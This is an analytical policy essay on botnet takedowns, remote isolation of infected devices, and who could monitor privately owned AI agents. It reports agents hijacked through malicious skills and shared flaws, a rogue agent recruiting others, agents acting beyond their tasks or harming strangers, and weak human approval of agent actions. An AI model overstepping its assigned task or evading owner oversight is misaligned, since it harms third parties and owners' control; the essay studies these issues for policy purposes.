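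The legal authority for the changes to the lists is also unclear. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions seizing domain names and credits CrowdStrike's team with the operation on the network, but it does not mention a court order for altering data on owners' machines.

The Gootloader operation in November had clearer authority. With court authorisation, the U.S. Department of Justice and the FBI removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so cleaning a small number of servers removed the means of infecting many more. Shadowserver again helped notify victims. It is too soon to know whether either botnet will return.

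### Does it work to isolate or warn owners?

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Çetin and colleagues ran with a European internet provider between November 2017 and April 2018. Of 123 customers with Mirai infections, they randomly assigned 40 to isolation, 40 to an email warning, and 43 to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days. The isolated customers could reach only 41 approved web domains, including webmail and online banking. They also got the warning by email, and could end the isolation themselves by reporting on a form what they had done about the infection.

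The researchers counted a customer as clean if the infection had disappeared within 14 days and did not reappear in the next 21.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and warned | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Warned by email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not told for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Isolated customers got rid of the infection more often than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The email made no detectable difference. At the control group's rate, about 30 of the 40 isolated customers would have got rid of the infection anyway, so isolation probably changed the outcome for about seven of them. Because the sample is small, the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

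Many customers recovered without help partly because Mirai exists only in a device's working memory, so unplugging the device removes it. But a vulnerable device should soon be infected again. When the researchers connected seven such devices to the internet after a restart, six caught Mirai again, in 48 minutes or less on average. Yet in a separate group of 97 customers whom the provider had isolated earlier, only five (5 per cent) showed signs of infection again in the next five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain this satisfactorily, and they had no comparison group, so the low rate can't be attributed to isolation.

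Of the 137 isolated customers in the two groups, 22 told the provider that isolation kept them from working, and some who ran small businesses from home lost money. Many misunderstood the problem. About a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for a camera, although many people also unplugged the right device. Providers have little reason to isolate customers, since they pay for the help desk and risk losing angry customers, while other people get the benefit.

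Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, ran a second experiment with 177 customers and telephoned 95 of them. Only 24 per cent of the people who had received a warning followed all five recommended steps, but 92 per cent followed at least one. Of the 50 warned customers they reached, 43 got rid of the infection, compared with 23 of the 45 who had not been warned. Asked why they had acted, half of the isolated customers said simply that they wanted their internet back. (Only 16 people in the experiment got an email alone, too few to show whether emails work.)

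Çetin (2019) comes closest to testing the case of a faulty agent, because it studied machines that were vulnerable but not infected. It covered 1,688 customers whose equipment attackers could use to amplify a flood of traffic. Among customers the provider isolated, 87 per cent fixed the problem, compared with 76 per cent of those it emailed and just over half of those it did not notify. Warnings may therefore do more good than the Mirai experiment suggests, at least when owners have a specific setting to change.

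Japan has tried to warn owners before criminals reach their devices. Its NOTICE programme, which began in February 2019, scans the country's internet addresses and tries common passwords on the cameras and routers it finds. This would normally be illegal, so parliament first changed the law governing the research institute that does it. When a password works, the institute tells the internet provider, which warns the customer. According to the first results, published in June 2019, the institute had scanned about 90 million addresses. It found tens of thousands of devices with a password prompt but got into only 147. The programme later tried more passwords and found more devices. These figures count the owners who needed a warning, but without a control group they don't measure how many fixed their devices because of one.

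### Should the state act on private machines?

One argument for remote action is that an infected machine mostly harms other people, so its owner doesn't feel the damage and often doesn't act. Three-quarters of customers in the Mirai experiment did recover without being told, but they were helped by the fact that Mirai disappears when a device is unplugged. Sality, which survived restarts, lasted 23 years. The intervention can also be very small. For example, sending Coreflood a command to exit stops only a program that no owner wants.

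Critics object first to the secrecy. A judge approves the operation after hearing only from the government, and owners can't contest an operation they don't know about. Telling them afterwards may not help much, because they may not read the message. When Çetin and colleagues telephoned 16 customers who had been warned only by email, just eight remembered the email. An owner who missed the FBI's message about PlugX wouldn't know they had anything to complain about.

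The command could also damage the machine, because nobody can test every combination of software on thousands of private computers. The FBI tested the PlugX command and found that it did not affect computers' legitimate functions, and the owners who let the FBI uninstall Coreflood reported no harm. Attackers may also fight back, as the hackers behind a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices did when the FBI acted against it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

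Acting on a shared service can do more damage than acting on the infected machines. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take control of domain names belonging to No-IP, an American company whose service some botnets used. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious traffic, but its system could not handle the volume, and No-IP said about 1.8 million of its customers lost service.

The objection about precedent has become stronger. In 2011 the government would not delete Coreflood without permission. Ten years later the FBI deleted hackers' files from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners first. In January 2024 it also changed the firewall settings of hundreds of small office and home routers in a network run by Russian military intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. Each step was modest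 and had a good reason, but a government that can delete malware could use the same method on any program it calls malicious. Other governments could do the same to computers abroad, as the German police did with Emotet.

Remote action still seems justified when the owner never chose to install the software, a judge has approved the exact command, and the authorities publish what they did. The first condition would rule out remote action against most agents, because their owners chose to install them.

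### When the machines run agents

An owner loses nothing when the police delete Coreflood, but a command that removed an agent could destroy a half-finished tax return, a year of notes that exist nowhere else, and evidence of what went wrong. If authorities ever act on agents in bulk, the Coreflood command is a better model than the PlugX one. The authorities would stop the program, leave its files alone, and let the owner restart it after fixing the problem.

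Botnet takedown methods fit best when someone has hijacked many agents at once. Most agents have no common control server, because each takes orders from its own owner. But a hijacker would need some way to reach all the hijacked agents, such as a server or a web page that they check for instructions. Police could seize it, and the agents could then go back to working for their owners.

There are already signs of such hijackings. In October, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that was searching for exposed language models and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more ordinary method, which uses the add-ons, or skills, that owners install. Some attackers copied genuine skills and added code to steal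 passwords later, and one family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. A download does not necessarily mean a victim, and stealing passwords is different from taking control of an agent, but the same add-ons could do both.

Researchers have also found a flaw that many agents share. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that nine popular AI platforms were open to "HalluSquatting", in which an attacker exploits things a model makes up and could use them to build a botnet. This was a demonstration, not an attack in progress. No authority appears to have remotely stopped private agents in bulk so far.

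Suppose 100,000 agents share a flaw and a hijacker has taken over 3,000 of them. Each hijacked agent does $200 of damage to strangers a day, and stopping an agent costs its owner $10 a day. Stopping all 100,000 would cost owners $1 million a day to prevent $600,000 of harm, which would be worthwhile only if more than 5 per cent were hijacked. Stopping just the 3,000 would prevent the same harm for $30,000 a day, but investigators would have to be able to tell which agents are taking orders from the hijacker. Police rarely face this problem with a botnet, because every machine in it is infected.

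A fault that no hijacker caused would be harder to deal with. If a bad software update made thousands of agents delete strangers' files, the authorities would have no criminal's server to seize. American police might also be unable to get a warrant under the amended Rule 41, because its provision for machines in many districts applies to computers that a hacker has damaged, and nobody would have hacked the owners' computers. The authorities would mostly have to rely on the developer to publish a corrected version.

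Owners might install a correction faster than they would fix a camera, because they use their agents every day and would notice if a provider cut them off. But restarting an agent would not help as it does with a device infected by Mirai. An OpenClaw agent keeps its memory in files, so a malicious instruction saved there would survive a restart. Far fewer than three-quarters of owners would probably solve the problem by accident.

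The provider in the Mirai experiment let isolated customers use webmail and online banking, two of the services through which an agent can do the most damage. A walled garden for agents would have to block automated access to both while still letting owners use them in person.

Even an emailed warning might not reach an owner. Many owners have their agent read their email, and the agent could treat the warning as spam or summarise it badly. A hijacked agent could delete it. A telephone call or a letter would be slower and more expensive, but much more likely to reach the owner.

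## Who monitors agents with many owners

Someone has to monitor an agent, watching its behaviour or settings closely enough to notice harm, before anyone can warn its owner. Monitoring is separate from identification, which connects an agent to a person. A drone register identifies owners without recording where their drones fly, while industrial equipment can often be monitored without identifying its owner. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted about 134,000 machines running industrial control systems in early 2026. Roughly 70 per cent were on consumer and mobile networks, where public records name the network company rather than whoever runs the equipment. Lake (2026), in *2026 State of the Internet*, calls this the "exposure notification gap". Agents on home connections have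 the same gap, because a scanner can find one without learning whom to warn.

Five parties could plausibly do the monitoring:

| Monitor | What it can see | What it misses | Incentive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Everything on the machine | Whatever they don't read or understand | Strong for their own losses, weak for strangers' | Their time |
| Model provider | Every exchange with its own model, tied to an account | Models run at home or by other companies, and effects outside its systems | Reputation and fear of lawsuits | Low per agent, since software does most of it |
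| Host | Payments, traffic and services open to the internet | What the agent is trying to do, and all home machines | Weak | Low for scanning, high for investigating |
| Websites and people | The finished act | Everything before it, and often who was behind it | Strong, but only for harm to themselves | Falls on the victims |
| State | Open services, complaints, and what a court lets it obtain | Most private activity | Public duty, with many competing priorities | Staff, and the public's privacy |

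### Owners who approve almost everything

The owner has the best view of what an agent does, and agent software relies on this by asking the owner to approve risky steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for routine commands. Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, participants stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 per cent. Participants blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

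Anthropic published these results to justify letting the classifier replace most manual approvals, so it had an interest in the outcome. Independent evidence is consistent with them, though. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants wrote rules for their agent in advance. Their agents took 148 actions that went beyond the task, and the participants had personally approved 133 of them. Most of their rules only told the agent to ask again later. A flat ban on sharing private data would have blocked every overreach of that kind without stopping any necessary action.

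Weak review is partly due to the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. Users seem to review larger decisions better. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, so asking an owner to approve a plan may be more useful than asking about forty commands.

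Experienced users of AI agents seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about a fifth of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that experienced users also interrupt more often. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their oversight with the risk of the task and the time they had.

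Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who write software. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that non-technical users are often ill-equipped to recognise an attack. Keeping up with known flaws would also take a lot of work. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day.

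A firm can assign someone to monitor its agents. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists who oversee companies' agents. Nearly all wanted to begin with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are still running. Someone who owns three agents could easily write that list, but no manager will ask them for it.

### Model providers and hosts

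Model providers can automatically search every exchange with their models, and their published misuse reports show that this sometimes works. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as security testers. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it, banning accounts and notifying victims.

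Reports like this list what a provider caught, and nobody outside the company knows how much it missed. They also concern serious crime, whereas the traffic from Andrew's agent, which cancelled a stranger's place at a gym, probably looked like someone booking a class. An owner can also divide the work among providers. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone attacker who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, so each company could see only part of the operation.

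Hosts see less of an agent's work, but a few of them can reach many agents. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) is a year-long study of publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. About 26 per cent of the internet addresses appeared on only one day, so a list of addresses soon goes out of date. Hosting was much more concentrated, so action by a few companies could affect a substantial share of the machines.

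The same seems true of OpenClaw. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) found that about half of the 63,070 exposed installations counted in March were on servers run by Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Those companies have their customers' contact details, so they could scan their own networks and email warnings without reading anybody's files. Any further investigation would cost them more than a customer paying $5 a month is worth.

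### Websites, victims and the state

A website's operator can see an agent's requests but can't be sure what sent them. Programs that visit websites usually send a label identifying themselves, but GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* reports that attackers forge the labels of those companies' web crawlers while searching for leaked passwords. Agents can also pass as people. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent's behaviour is better evidence than its label. GitHub's record of 59 hours of regular activity showed that MJ Rathbun was software, but Scott Shambaugh checked it only after he had a reason to.

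Victims like Shambaugh have the strongest reason to report an agent, but they can do so only after the harm has happened. Some never find out that an agent was responsible. For example, the person whom Andrew's agent removed from the waitlist may have blamed the gym.

Companies and charities do much of the monitoring that one might expect from the state. In November 2026 the non-profit Shadowserver announced daily scans for 15 tools that let AI agents find and exploit vulnerable computers with little human help (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Shadowserver found about 4,200 copies of these tools open to the internet.

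China has instead monitored agents through employers. CyberDesserts reports that in March 2026 the authorities restricted OpenClaw on office devices at state enterprises and government agencies, and told bank employees to declare existing installations for a security review. The restrictions also covered personal phones connected to company networks. This approach does not reach self-employed hobbyists.

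### Scans for exposed OpenClaw agents

An OpenClaw owner manages the agent through a control panel in a web browser. By default, only the machine running the agent can open the panel, but owners who want access from anywhere sometimes expose the panel to the whole internet. Scanners try every public internet address and record which ones respond like an OpenClaw panel.

Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how people leave OpenClaw exposed to the internet. Many rent a cheap server, find that OpenClaw blocks outside connections, and turn off the protection or put another program in front of it. OpenClaw still requires a password or token in most cases, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a".

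Censys saw two exposed OpenClaw panels on 11 January 2026. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, also from Censys, counted 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier, though most still required a token. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security firm Hunt.io, then found more than 17,500 installations with a flaw that let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link. SecurityScorecard published a larger scan on 9 February, which found 40,214 exposed instances, 63 per cent of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that attackers could have run their own commands on 12,812 of the exposed instances.

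| Scan | Date in 2026 | Exposed | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 11 January | 2 | Not given |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Not given |
| Hunt.io | 3 February | Not given | More than 17,500, to one flaw |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 in all | Not given |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 40,214 | 63 per cent |
| CyberDesserts, using Censys data | 31 March | 63,070 | Not given |
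| Censys | 7 April | 85,478 | Not given |
| Censys | July | More than 54,000 | Not given |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Bitsight added up every distinct installation it saw over 13 days, while Censys counted those visible at one time. Even SecurityScorecard's own figures differ. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* says 35.4 per cent were vulnerable, perhaps because it covers a different moment or only the most serious flaws. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* repeats a range of 65,000 to 180,000, and *ASTELD* (2026) repeats a figure above 500,000. The safest way to track a trend is to use figures from a single scanner.

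The warnings of late January and February did not bring the count down. SecurityScorecard said exposure normally falls after a first scan as owners fix the problem, but this time it kept rising because new owners arrived faster than existing ones fixed it. Censys's count roughly quadrupled between 31 January and 7 April. CyberDesserts claims a 53 per cent fall between February and the end of March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's peak of 135,000 with a count from Censys.

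The later drop is probably real. Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that more than 54,000 panels were exposed as of July, about 37 per cent fewer than in April. Some owners may have followed the advice, and others may have lost interest and shut the server down. CyberDesserts points out that an owner who closes the panel to outsiders also drops out of the count, though the agent keeps all its permissions.

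Businesses can respond much faster to warnings. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that about 1.9 per cent of exposed servers running Cleo, a file-transfer product for companies, had been upgrading each month. The rate jumped to 38.4 per cent after the disclosure of a critical flaw, and 63 per cent had upgraded by January 2025, after attackers began exploiting it. Those companies had IT staff and were under attack, so private owners would probably be slower.

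All these scans check agents' settings but don't monitor what the agents do. A scan would have counted Rathbun if its panel was open, but would not have detected the attack on Shambaugh. Scans also miss most agents behind a home router.

### What random inspections can deter

A regulator doesn't need to inspect everyone to make a rule effective. An owner who cares only about money will obey if the expected fine exceeds what they save by disobeying. With *p* as the chance of getting caught, *F* as the fine and *S* as the saving, that means

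p × F > S

If inspectors visit 2,000 of 100,000 owners in a year, each owner has a 2 per cent chance of a visit. To deter someone who saves $100 a year by skipping a precaution, the fine must exceed $5,000 ($100 ÷ 0.02). If inspectors miss half of the breaches, the fine must exceed $10,000.

Fines that large are hard to impose on individuals. Some owners couldn't pay, and a court may find $5,000 disproportionate for someone who left a setting unchanged and hurt nobody. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that this applies to the states too. Entering homes is also difficult, because under *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) even a housing inspector generally needs a warrant if the resident refuses. The regulator would also need a list of owners to choose from, which would require some form of registration. And no fine will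 deter an owner who has never heard of the inspections.

Lower fines require more inspections. If the maximum fine were $500, the regulator would have to visit more than 20,000 owners a year. It could use scans to choose whom to visit. If 10,000 of the 100,000 owners had exposed panels, 2,000 inspections among them would give each a 20 per cent chance of a visit, and a fine just above $500 would be enough to deter them. The other 90,000 would then face no risk of inspection.

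Checking everyone automatically would be better where the rule allows it. Since 2011 Britain has compared its vehicle register with the insurance database and sent warnings, then £100 penalties, to the keepers of uninsured cars. The penalty can be small because the chance of detection is high. A regulator could do the same with the automatic reports on agents' settings that an insurer might require, although anyone who can edit the software could falsify them.

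### Incident reports mostly come from the press

Nobody knows how often private agents harm strangers, partly because hardly anyone has to report it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its entry on OpenClaw, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, combines deleted emails, a wiped hard drive, a security flaw and malicious add-ons. One linked article is an interview about robots that, according to the monitor's own note, reports no actual harm. An insurer could not work out an accident rate from entries like this one.

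The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts public submissions and has human editors, but it too relies largely on press reports. Journalists cover strange or alarming stories. The gym case became public because Andrew talked about it, but a neighbour who loses some photographs is unlikely to call a newspaper.

At a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, asked Congress to make AI developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the law professor Paul Ohm told the same hearing that agents were exposing gaps in the laws against cyberattacks. California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. Kokotajlo's proposal and the California law both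 apply to companies. A developer's log might include harm by a private agent that used its model, but only if somebody told the developer or the developer's own systems detected it.

Drone law has a reporting duty on a more suitable scale. Pilots who fly under the FAA's small-drone rules, which generally don't cover hobbyists, must report a serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, within ten days. An agent's owner would have a reason not to report, since the report could become evidence against them. American aviation partly addresses this problem too. NASA collects confidential safety reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar waiver for agents' owners could cover the fine without affecting the victim's claim for damages.

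### Privacy

To monitor a private agent's activity, a provider or an official has to search its owner's emails, medical letters and bank statements. The people who wrote to the owner never agreed to this. A provider already processes the text to run the model, so the objection is mainly to storing it, searching it for misconduct and passing it on. If the law required providers to report suspicious owners, the state could watch millions of households without asking a judge. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer has been. An agent's logs can reveal much more about its owner than those location records do.

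Providers can learn a lot about how people use agents without singling anyone out. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people in an analysis it describes as "privacy-preserving". Similar studies could measure how often agents overreach, but they can't stop a particular agent, and its owner still has to trust the company with the original text.

Another option is to leave the logs with the owner and open them only after harm occurs. German law does something similar for automated cars, which must record when the system or the driver was in control. The authorities can ask for the data, and so can an accident victim who needs it for a claim. Otherwise, the data must normally be deleted after six months.

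An agent's owner can delete or rewrite a log. Rewriting is the easier problem. Each night the software could calculate a short code from the day's log and send only the code to an outside body. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the code, but later changing even one word of the log would produce a different code, so a court could tell that the owner had altered it. The code can't restore a deleted log, but presuming that owners without logs are at fault would discourage deletion. This seems the best arrangement for most private agents, though it can't stop harm as it happens.

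Random audits would catch some problems earlier and leave most owners alone in any given year. But if auditors checked 2 per cent of owners each year, an owner would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one audit in a decade, probably without having done anything wrong. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by checking only settings and permissions, and asking for a judge's approval before reading any messages. But they might have found little to criticise in Rathbun's setup, which ran on a separate machine with its own accounts, much as security guides recommend.
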